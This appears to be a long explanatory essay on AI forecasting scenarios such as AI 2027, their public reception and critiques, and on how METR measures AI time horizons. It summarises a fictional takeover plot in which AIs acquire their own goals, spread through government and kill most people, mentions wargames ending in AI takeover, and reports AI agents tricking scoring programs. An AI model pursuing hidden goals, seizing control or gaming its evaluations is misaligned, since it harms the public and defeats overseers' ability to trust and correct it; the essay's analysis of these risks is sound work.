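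Labelling a story as fact or fiction generally made no difference to its effect on readers in Green and Brock's studies. A note saying that a scenario is only one of many possible futures may therefore do little to make it less persuasive. However, the average effect of stories is modest. A 2016 meta-analysis by Kurt Braddock and James Dillard found a correlation of about 0.17 between reading a narrative and holding beliefs consistent with it. These studies mostly used short texts that the readers had not chosen. People who choose to read a 50-page AI scenario may argue with it more, or may already agree with it.

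### Using a scenario to test a plan

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), the AI Futures Project argues for writing scenarios because many proposals for handling advanced AI sound sensible in the abstract but run into trouble once someone tries to write a plausible story in which they improve the world. The writer has to decide who acts, when, and how everyone else responds. Working out these details exposes assumptions that a slogan can hide, so the writer can then repair the proposal.

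Anyone who writes a story in which the United States and China agree to slow down AI has to ask what happens if the deal collapses after several years. By then the world might have a hundred times as much computing power for AI. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that ten times as much would make AI research perhaps three times as fast, so a hundred times as much would make it roughly ten times as fast. Both countries would then be in a faster race than the one they had escaped. Plan A therefore has each country build its new data centres where the other could destroy them. Readers may doubt that any government would accept this, but someone who had only written "slow down AI" would probably not have noticed the problem it addresses.

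Wargames have revealed other problems. In one game that Kokotajlo described to 80,000 Hours, governments restricted computing power without making companies open up their research. After a few years, researchers had learned little about making AI safe. A new administration then lifted the limits, and AI took over. Something similar happened in roughly two games, which suggests that a slowdown achieves little unless people use the time well.

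People who propose a plan usually also write the story that tests it, and they can make almost any plan succeed in that story. One safeguard is to check whether each actor's behavior fits its incentives. In replies to readers on the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo counts it against a plan if it works only when a major actor behaves very differently than its incentives suggest, unless there is a good argument that the actor will. One reader pointed out that scenarios also make unstated assumptions about who has the authority to pause development or overrule someone else.

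The games have a similar weakness. About ten of the roughly 100 games so far tested Plan A, and they went much better on average than the rest. But they started from the assumption that both countries had already informally agreed to try something like it, and Kokotajlo lists a major deal with China among the parts least likely to happen. The games therefore provide some evidence about how the plan would work if governments adopted it, but no evidence about whether governments will adopt it.

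Scenarios also make it easier to find mistakes later. A forecaster who describes the events of a particular year can be proved wrong, unlike one who says only that AI "could become dangerous". Kokotajlo and colleagues gave this as a reason for making their predictions concrete. Dates are also useful in exploratory sets, whose scenarios were not offered as forecasts. In "Plateau", AI progress has largely stalled by late 2026. But Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours in July 2026 that the length of the coding tasks AI can complete seemed to be growing even faster than exponentially. If that is right, policymakers can give "Plateau" less attention.

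### When one path crowds out the others

A vivid scenario may help its authors think and still mislead readers, who can remember the one future it describes and forget that there were others. Richard Ngo, who advised on *AI 2040*, wanted the authors to remove the dates so that people would not fix on the year. Zvi disagrees, arguing that a story has to choose one path and that critics would have mocked a scenario without dates. Both can be right, because a story needs dates to be checkable, but people also remember those dates.

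Adding more endings should help, and some evidence supports this. In experiments published in 1995, Edward Hirt and Keith Markman asked people to explain why an event might turn out one way, which made them think that outcome more likely. The bias shrank when people also explained a second outcome, even if it was not the opposite of the first, but only if they found the second outcome plausible. An ending that readers think was added only to reassure them may therefore do little.

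The alternatives also need to differ in their assumptions about how AI will develop. Both endings of *AI 2027* come after AI has automated AI research in 2027, so a reader who compares them considers two results of very fast progress and none of slower progress. The five plans in *AI 2040* differ in what the American government does in 2029, but all of them assume that superintelligence is close. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the AI Futures Project tries to cover its uncertainty about timing by using a different year in each scenario, but this only helps people who read more than one. The Centre for Future Generations does better because its scenarios differ on the technology itself.

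Working through many detailed scenarios can also make people's probabilities inconsistent. Philip Tetlock asked experts on Canada and Japan to consider detailed scenarios for those countries' futures. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. The experts had raised the probability of each outcome after considering a scenario that led to it, without lowering the others to compensate. Open-minded experts were more prone to this than those committed to one big theory.

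Stated probabilities address this, because an author who has to make the branches add up to 100% can't raise one without lowering another. Readers may still ignore them. In a 1973 experiment, Kahneman and Tversky described a man and asked how likely he was to be an engineer. Participants gave nearly the same answers whether they were told that 30% or 70% of the group he came from were engineers. A 1996 review by Jonathan Koehler concluded that people use such background figures more often than that experiment suggests, so the figures are worth giving.

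Where the odds appear probably matters. *AI 2040* gives its odds in a supplement, while the main text follows Plan A for 90 pages. If "3–15%" appeared next to Plan A at the point where the president chooses it, readers would at least know before going on that the authors expect a different choice.

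## How published scenarios were received

*AI 2027* opens in mid-2025 with clumsy AI assistants and follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses each of its AI systems to help build the next. Early in 2027 China steals one of them. By the end of that year AI has taken over AI research and become superintelligent, and OpenBrain's staff have found signs that it has goals of its own. Someone leaks the evidence to the New York Times, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending the committee votes to continue. The AIs spread through government and industry, the American and Chinese systems agree to what looks like a peace deal, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending OpenBrain switches to a safer design and gets an AI that does what its makers want, though they can't be sure of this at the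 time. A few people end up with enormous power.

Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, that he and his co-authors tried for a while to write a happier ending to AI 2027, in which people had much longer than a few months to make AI safe, but could not find a politically believable way for that to happen. Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a sympathetic reader, found even the ending they kept too hopeful. He wrote in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* that it contained "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles".

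### Attention and influence

Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that within a few weeks almost a million people had visited the website and 166,000 had watched an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Kokotajlo also appeared on the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork* and on Glenn Beck's conservative talk show, and members of the team gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. By June 2025 a YouTube video about the scenario had millions of views. These figures don't measure how many people read the whole scenario.

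In the AXRP interview, published in August 2026 but recorded some months earlier, Lifland said the response was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected, and mostly positive. Even some people who disagreed with the scenario thought it worth reading. But readers focused on the date more than the authors had expected, partly because of the title, and some were annoyed to learn that 2027 was not the authors' median. Lifland thought many readers had still updated in the right direction, towards taking an early arrival seriously.

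He was more disappointed by the lack of good rival scenarios, which the original scenario was meant to provoke. One of the first, *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, described a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delaying the takeoff into the 2030s. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that a story built from likely steps should include none of these shocks, because each was less likely than not, even though at least one would probably happen. If three independent shocks each have a 30% chance, the chance of at least one is 66%. Harms had made the same point and predicted that people would look back on the original scenario as too fast, because some unlikely event would have slowed things down.

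The best evidence that the scenario reached the top of the US government is a May 2025 interview in which Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper by a recent guest on Douthat's podcast. Vance didn't name the paper, but Kokotajlo had been on the show shortly before. When Douthat asked whether the United States might need to pause AI development, Vance worried that China would not pause too.

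Marcus claims much more, saying that the White House took its cues from popular podcasts, that those podcasts were "all in on AI 2027", and that many of the scenario's themes turned up in Washington's talking points. The scenario could plausibly have reached officials this way, but Marcus doesn't identify a decision they would have made differently without it. AI companies and other writers had been telling Washington for years that AGI was close and that China was the rival to beat. In the ending of *AI 2027* that its authors thought more likely, the race with China leads to extinction, so if officials took the idea of racing from the scenario, they missed its warning.

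Marcus also argues that such stories are "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic, because investors who think AGI is imminent will give them astounding amounts of money. He adds that outside groups with a talent for science fiction distract people from the flaws in the companies' own claims.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues do not appear to have answered this charge directly. Their record makes it unlikely that they meant to help AI companies raise money. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth, and the group has since called for AI development to pause or slow down a lot. But Marcus's objection is about the story's effect, and a story can help a company raise money even if its writers want the company to stop. It is hard to tell whether this one did, because investors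 were already eager when it appeared. In their spring 2025 reply to critics, Kokotajlo and colleagues pointed out that Safe Superintelligence, a start-up without a product, had a valuation of $30 billion.

### A physicist takes the model apart

*AI 2027* came with five research supplements. The most detailed criticism came in June 2025 from the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, and addressed the timelines supplement. That supplement estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do an AI company's coding far faster and more cheaply than its engineers. The simpler of its two methods started from a time horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate and calculated when that horizon would reach the length needed for a superhuman coder. One forecaster set that length at a month and a half of human work, and another, Lifland, at ten years.

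The answer depends on how the time horizon grows. The forecasters gave a 40–45% chance to *superexponential* growth, meaning growth faster than exponential. In their version, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then:

4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9<sup>2</sup> + … = 45 × (1 − 0.9<sup>n</sup>) months

The total never exceeds 45 months, however large n gets, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years from any starting point. A Reddit user, Peter Johnson, had noticed this earlier and changed the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The simulation still gave mid-2026 as the most likely date for a superhuman coder, though the median moved to 2035.

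The table shows the effect for the month-and-a-half target. It leaves out a further adjustment the forecasters made for AI speeding up AI research.

| Starting time horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 206 months | 45 months |

On the superexponential curve, an AI that starts out 60 billion times less capable reaches the target only 16 months later. This result is very sensitive to the assumed 10% reduction in time per doubling, which the original model treated as certain. With Lifland's ten-year target, a 5% reduction gives a forecast of about 51 months, and a 20% reduction gives about 22 months.

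Replying to Johnson, Kokotajlo and colleagues defended the curve roughly as an approximation that only has to work for a few years. They admitted that the implementation was "quick-and-dirty", but said nobody should apply it to "a sloth with an abacus", because the reasons for expecting superexponential growth would not hold at that level. Their main reason was that longer tasks demand fewer and fewer new skills. Someone who can manage a one-month project needs to learn little more to manage a two-month one, whereas going from one day to two may be a bigger step. titotal doubted this, especially for AI systems that learn from examples, since the internet has many more tutorials for short tasks than for year-long ones.

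METR had only 11 data points at the time, too few to show which growth curve was right. titotal fitted two superexponential curves to them almost equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, and the other gave a time horizon of a few months in that year. titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it implied AI research was going about 66% faster than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had put the benefit from AI tools at 3–30%.

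The other method, which the authors preferred, first estimated when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, then added time for the remaining gaps between such tests and real work. The supplement showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. titotal at first accused them of hiding this, then apologised after finding the dates in a table.

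The *AI 2027* website showed a steeply rising curve of time horizons that the scenario's model had not produced. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander shared versions of it on social media and on Alexander's blog as new AI systems came out, treating it as the scenario's prediction. The caption described doublings that got 15% easier each time, rather than the model's 10%, and the first version left out the two earliest AI systems. When Lifland plotted real simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, he agreed that the published curve did not represent them. Comparing new AI systems with that curve therefore did not test the model's predictions.

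The authors paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They apologised for the chart, dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth, and agreed that the supplement should have been clearer about how much it relied on judgement. Lifland had posted a revised model shortly before the critique appeared. It treated the 10% as uncertain, and the two methods gave medians of 2029 and 2030. The revised model still gave a 25–40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

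Lifland and Kokotajlo rejected titotal's broader conclusion that people should not base life decisions on "shoddy toy models". They replied that some important factors have no data yet, so a forecaster has to estimate them or leave them out, and that their model was still the least bad one available. titotal declined to offer an alternative and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. This is good advice when such a plan exists, but some decisions depend on timing.

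titotal was right about the superexponential curve, and the authors' later work more or less concedes it. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project counted disagreement about superexponential growth, which can lead to vastly different dates, among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons. It now gives the most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Lifland was also glad that he had not fully trusted the old model. It had given him a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, and he had moved his own forecast to 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes.

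The critique weakened the scenario less than many readers supposed, because its authors had not derived the story from the model. They chose 2027 early on, when it was Kokotajlo's median forecast, and built the model alongside the story, largely as a check. By one author's estimate, the model took about 5% as much effort as the scenario. This defence is limited, because many readers thought the date was based on the graphs and code, and the authors had not stated prominently enough that it rested mainly on judgement.

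### Grading the scenario against events

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the scenario's first nine months with what had happened. For each numerical prediction, the group estimated how fast events were moving relative to the scenario, with 1 meaning on pace and 0.5 meaning half as fast.

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
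| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading US company's lead over its US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The group averaged the scores within each category, such as computing power or revenue, before combining them. Averaging all 15 predictions directly would have given 75%, and their median would have been 84%, because seven were about computing power, which had grown mostly as predicted. The group had a reasonable argument for its method, since computing power matters less than what AI can do with it, but the choice changed the result by up to 19 percentage points.

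Grading against the faulty chart also made the scenario look less accurate than it was. The time horizons METR measured were rising at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation in which superhuman coders arrived in March 2027.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also use the overall score, 65% of the scenario's pace, to forecast. In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, this transition would start in late 2027 and finish in mid-2029. They then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

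By August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70–90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. At 75%, companies would have an Automated Coder by mid-2027. Progress may well have sped up, but this grade is not directly comparable with the earlier one because the group had since dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions and late-2025 computing predictions. The coding benchmark prediction had been among the least accurate, so removing it probably raised the score, but removing the computing predictions, which had mostly come true, may have lowered it.

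*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outsider's forum post from autumn 2025, had given a more generous estimate. It judged that reality was about one month behind the scenario after six months, which is roughly 83% of the scenario's pace.

AI 2027's political predictions were less accurate than its technological ones. In the scenario, the Chinese government combines its AI companies into one national effort in mid-2026, which had not happened. The fictional company OpenBrain has also protected itself against criminal hackers and disloyal staff by then. The group doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI met that standard, since neither was secure against its own AI agents. The biggest numerical error was the prediction that more people would name AI as the country's most important problem. The survey the group had chosen showed no increase, even though the group thought AI had become much more prominent.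 Harms had objected in 2025 to both China's sudden awakening to AI and the single leading American company, and had been right about both so far.

Many of the correct predictions were easy, including, according to the grading, a passage on how companies train their models that was already true when the scenario came out. None of the grades covers the claims that made the story famous, that AIs will develop their own goals and take over, so the pace score will be perfect if AI progress follows the schedule exactly, even if the AIs turn out to be obedient.

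### The earlier scenario

People took *AI 2027* seriously partly because Kokotajlo had written a similar scenario before. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he posted "What 2026 Looks Like", which also went year by year, on the forum LessWrong. According to the *AI 2027* website, the earlier scenario anticipated the rise of chatbots, models that reason in steps, American controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million.

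"What 2026 Looks Like" also made some predictions that were clearly wrong. Kokotajlo expected AI to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already beating most of its human opponents in an online league in 2022. He also expected AI propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into ideological territories, which has happened much less than he described.

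"What 2026 Looks Like" is decent evidence that Kokotajlo is good at projecting trends a few years ahead. It is weaker evidence for *AI 2027*, because its story ends in 2026, before AI takes over AI research. It also became well known largely because its predictions had turned out well. Anyone judging scenarios as a forecasting method would also need to count the forgotten ones.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, bet the authors that *AI 2027* would prove less accurate than the 2021 piece. If Kulveit is right in April 2028, he wins $100; otherwise he pays $800. At those odds, the authors need only an 11% chance of winning to break even. They nevertheless complained in their blog post that accepting the bet was "basically giving money away to Jan".

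### A scenario blamed for a market fall

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small firm with a popular investment newsletter, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written with Alap Shah. The piece, which Citrini called a "scenario, not a prediction", is written as a memo from June 2028. In it, AI agents have replaced so many office workers that US unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak. Companies lay off staff and spend the savings on more AI, which leads to more layoffs. Well-paid people then default on their mortgages, and software firms default on their loans as customers build their own programs.

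The next day the S&P 500 fell 1% and the Dow Jones index fell 1.7%, or 822 points. City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off* opens by saying the note "caused a sharp sell-off", but later says it was not the only cause. Most other accounts were more careful. The New York Times report *Bleak research report stokes AI debate on Wall Street* (Rennison, 2026) described the note as "cited as one factor" in a modest decline. The economist Paul Krugman thought it "may have played a role", but warned in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* that it is always hard to know why markets move on a given day.

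Around the same time, President Trump was replacing recently invalidated tariffs with new global ones, and Anthropic announced a tool for updating programs written in COBOL, an old language that many banks still use. IBM sells machines and services for such programs, and its shares fell 13%, their worst day since 2000.

The better evidence for an effect comes from the companies the scenario named. The Daily Upside's *Hypothetical AI Doomsday Scenario Lights Up Wall Street’s HALO Trade* (2026) reports that shares in American Express fell 7.2% and those in the delivery company DoorDash 6.6%, and that Citrini had named both as likely victims. The COBOL tool is a poor explanation for DoorDash's fall. But individual shares had been swinging wildly for weeks. Rennison cites Barclays analysts as saying that the average share had moved nearly seven times as much as the index. A proper test would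 compare the named companies with similar ones that Citrini left out.

On Tuesday the S&P 500 rose 0.8%, to about 0.2% below Friday's close. The news reports support only the conclusion that the scenario probably contributed to large falls in a few shares, and perhaps to a small, brief fall in the whole market.

A fall in prices doesn't show that traders believed the memo. A trader who thinks it is nonsense still has a reason to sell DoorDash on Monday morning if other people seem likely to panic.

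Many professionals rejected the memo's argument. Christopher Waller, a governor of the Federal Reserve, admitted that he had not read it "deeply" but did not expect AI to cause a rapid rise in unemployment. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an article in Fortune, describes a long rebuttal by Citadel Securities, a large trading firm. Citadel pointed out that job postings for software engineers were up 11% on the year before. It also argued that mass automation would drive up the price of computing power until some human workers became cheaper again, and that higher productivity lowers prices and raises real incomes. Demand would collapse as in the memo only if the owners of AI left their profits unspent.

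That is a strong answer to the claim that the whole economy would run out of customers, but it is weaker on the mortgages, because a laid-off programmer still can't pay the bank if the money now goes to shareholders. Lichtenberg compares this to the Engels' pause, when British output per person grew for decades in the late 18th and early 19th centuries while wages stagnated.

Krugman compared the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play *The War of the Worlds*, which presented a Martian invasion as live news. The play is often said to have sent thousands of Americans into a panic, but the media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow have argued that few listeners panicked and that newspapers exaggerated the panic.

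## How the METR time-horizon chart is made

Each dot on METR's chart is an estimate of an AI's time horizon. METR times people on a set of tasks, records how often the AI succeeds at the same tasks, and calculates the horizon from the two. One of the calculations behind *AI 2027* started from a horizon of 15 minutes, based on METR's tests.

### Tasks, people and AI agents

METR needs tasks that range from trivial to very hard. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the original suite of 170 tasks from three collections. SWAA supplied 66 single-step tasks that take a person up to 30 seconds, such as a simple question about a programming language. HCAST supplied 97, most of which take between a minute and a few hours, and RE-Bench supplied seven AI research problems that take at least eight hours. One of the hardest tasks, repairing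 the control program of a four-wheeled robot, takes about 30 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

Nearly all the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result.

METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. Typically about four people attempt each task, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR leaves out failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times, which reduces the effect of one very slow person. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical study of the chart, reports that METR had no usable human time for 29% of the tasks and relied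 on an expert's figure instead.

METR then connects the AI to a *scaffold*, software that lets it use tools and work through many steps, and runs it six times on each task. Staff check for runs in which the AI tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work, and correct those scores. The whole process takes at least a week or two. The time the AI takes on a task does not affect the result, though when the AI succeeds, it is usually several times faster than a person.

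An AI's six runs at a task tend to end the same way. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that all the runs had the same result for 83% of AI-task pairs, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. METR therefore learns much less from repeating a task than it would from adding a new one.

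### Fitting the curve

For each AI, METR fits a *logistic curve*, which relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the time a person needs:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log<sub>2</sub>(t)

Here p is the chance that the AI succeeds and t is the human time in minutes. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, and it falls by β each time the task doubles in length. A computer picks the α and β that best match the recorded successes and failures, giving less weight to tasks that belong to a large family of similar ones. When the chance of success is 50%, the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% time horizon is:

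t<sub>50</sub> = 2<sup>α/β</sup>

The curve has two unknowns, α and β, so two points determine it. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread, gives METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 137 minutes at a 50% chance of success and 25 minutes at 80%. An 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Going from 25 to 137 minutes takes about 2.45 doublings, so β is 1.39 / 2.45, or about 0.57, and α is about 4.0. With these values, the curve gives a chance of success for tasks of any length.

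| Time a person needs | Chance that GPT-5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 30 hours | 11% |

Finally, METR plots each AI's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fits a straight line through the most capable models of their time. The earlier steps don't use release dates, so the method doesn't force the dots into a line. From 2019 to early 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024. METR also tried a linear trend and a hyperbolic one, which rises to infinity at a fixed date, but both fitted much worse than an exponential trend.

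### Why there is no 99% version

Few employers would hand over work that goes wrong half the time, so METR also publishes a horizon for 80% success. The two horizons can show very different amounts of progress. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, about twice GPT-5's, but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, almost the same as GPT-5's.

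Thomas Kwa of METR, one of the original paper's main authors, warns that the 80% figure is not a separate measurement. The fitted curve has only two parameters, so a change at one end also shifts the other. If a new model starts to solve some very long tasks, its curve becomes flatter, and its 80% horizon can drop even if the model is no worse at short tasks. This may explain some of the gap for Opus 4.5.

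Extending the curve for GPT-5 to 99% success gives a horizon of about half a minute, but this figure depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. Kwa estimates that to measure a 99% horizon properly, METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of length, more than it has in the whole suite. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them had faulty instructions or scoring, a perfect AI would succeed only 98% of the time, and METR would estimate its 99% horizon as zero.

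### When models solve most of the tasks

To find the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the AI usually fails. By early 2026 it was running out of them. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software tasks in the suite that should take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

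METR calculates these intervals by *bootstrapping*. A computer draws a random sample of the tasks, fits the curve again and records the horizon, repeating this many times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Some samples for Opus 4.6 would have contained very few tasks that it failed, too few to keep the estimated horizon from rising sharply. This is why the top of the interval is more than five times the estimate, while the bottom is a little under half of it. For most earlier models, the interval extended by a factor of about two in each direction.

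Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours. Choices in the analysis had also begun to matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularisation, a technique that keeps fitted curves from becoming too extreme. Correcting it lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20% but affected older models less.

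When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Longer tasks would solve the problem, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers could take weeks away from their jobs.

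### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published a new version of the chart, with tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can do tasks that take a person about a working week. The trend has continued, and the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

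METR also tested work that a program can't score, and the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tests. In one, models designed new ways to evaluate AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated the evaluation designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

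The gap probably comes partly from how companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems and gets a reward for each success, which works best when a computer can check the answer immediately. It may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. This also makes performance on such work hard to measure, and METR's Matt Putz expects that trends will remain hard to establish.

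OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents succeed at tasks from its own researchers' work. On tasks that need two to four hours of human work, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. An agent with a one-week horizon should do far better, so METR's tasks are evidently much easier for AI than OpenAI's. Success also varied with the type of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

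The gap looks larger at 80% success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the 80% horizon for real work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and broken tools, and at 9 minutes for Google. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview had already reached 4 hours. Naam estimates that projections from METR's data are now 33 times the real horizon at OpenAI and 41 times the real horizon at Google.

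Part of the difference comes from METR timing people who are new to a project. Naam mentions an estimate that an expert in the right field could be up to ten times faster. That could account for most of the gap, but a factor of three or four would remain.

### Extending the line to a month

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the wait until it reaches some target is:

months = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(target / current horizon)

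METR counts a working month as 167 hours, so a 16-hour time horizon would have to double about 3.4 times to reach a working month. That would take about 12 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and about 24 months if it doubles every seven.

| Horizon today | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 16 months | 31 months |
| 16 hours | 12 months | 24 months |
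| 32 hours | 9 months | 17 months |

If the estimate of today's horizon is off by a factor of two, the forecast date for reaching a target horizon shifts by one doubling time. An error in the doubling time itself shifts the date more, and the shift grows with the distance to the target. Kwa considers the long-run slope and the date for a one-month horizon the most important results of the original paper, more important than any particular model's horizon. On the slow trend, that date was 2030. Starting from the currently reported horizon of a 40-hour work week, a doubling time of 3.6 months puts it in mid-2027.

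The past trend isn't enough to tell whether growth will continue at a constant rate. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable models to METR's data. The models fit equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed greatly.

The meaning of a one-month horizon is also unclear. Kwa points out that most month-long jobs involve working with other people, and none of METR's original tasks required an AI to interact with a person. So METR could not say whether an AI with a horizon of several years would match an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager or one who works alone.

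### Witkin's objections

Witkin's main objections to the chart concern the tasks and the people METR timed on them. METR itself lists several ways its tasks are tidier than real work. A program scores them, nobody else takes part, resources are seldom scarce, a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt, and the situation mostly stays the same unless the AI changes it. METR also rated the tasks that take a minute or longer for "messiness". On the messier half, none of the models in the original paper succeeded more than 30% of the time, and Witkin argues that METR should have made this its main result.

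The 30% figure is old, since the paper came out in March 2025, but OpenAI's data show that the point about realism has held up well. METR largely accepts that point. On its website, METR says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do a professional's daily work, and that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. Kwa explains that more realistic tasks are hard to make because AI companies can train their models on anything a program can score. METR would therefore have to build tasks more realistic than the ones the companies build for training.

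METR also found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the lengths of the time horizons differed widely. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, but horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision were 40 to 100 times shorter. In a comment at Transformer, which published the critique, Witkin replied that many of the human times in those other tests were guesses, that their tasks were no more realistic, and that companies tune their models for all of them. This is a fair reply, since several tests with the same bias can agree and all be wrong. It applies less to OpenAI's figures, which come from researchers' actual work and also show rapid improvement, though from a much lower starting point.

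The HCAST team had 140 engineers, recruited mainly through the professional contacts of METR's staff. The chart originally relied on 286 of their successful attempts at 97 tasks, or about three per task. Witkin considers the group far too small, and drawn from too narrow a circle, to represent software engineers in general. The engineers earned $50 to $100 an hour, so they made more money by working slowly, but bonuses of another $25 to $150 an hour for finishing quickly and successfully would have worked against this.

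METR agrees that its human times are probably too long, but attributes this to the testers having less background knowledge than someone doing the same work in their own job. Kwa adds that top engineers would have been faster, and that different conventions for measuring human time could change the horizons by more than a quarter.

If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would also be twice as long as it should be. Correcting the mistake would lower all the dots by the same distance on a logarithmic scale, leaving the slope unchanged. So this part of Witkin's critique is a good reason to distrust a claim that some model has a 12-hour horizon, but a weaker reason to doubt that horizons double every few months.

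Witkin also objects that about a third of the HCAST tasks have solutions on the public internet, which models may have learned during training. Witkin treats this as a lesser problem than the human times, but it could affect the slope. If newer models have memorised more of the answers than older ones, some of the apparent progress is memorisation. METR keeps some tasks private and requires that the companies running the models store no data from them, but this doesn't protect tasks whose solutions are already public.

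### When a tenfold rise is a smaller gain

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They used *item-response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together. They replaced log<sub>2</sub>(t) with a flexible curve that could rise steeply in some places and level off in others.

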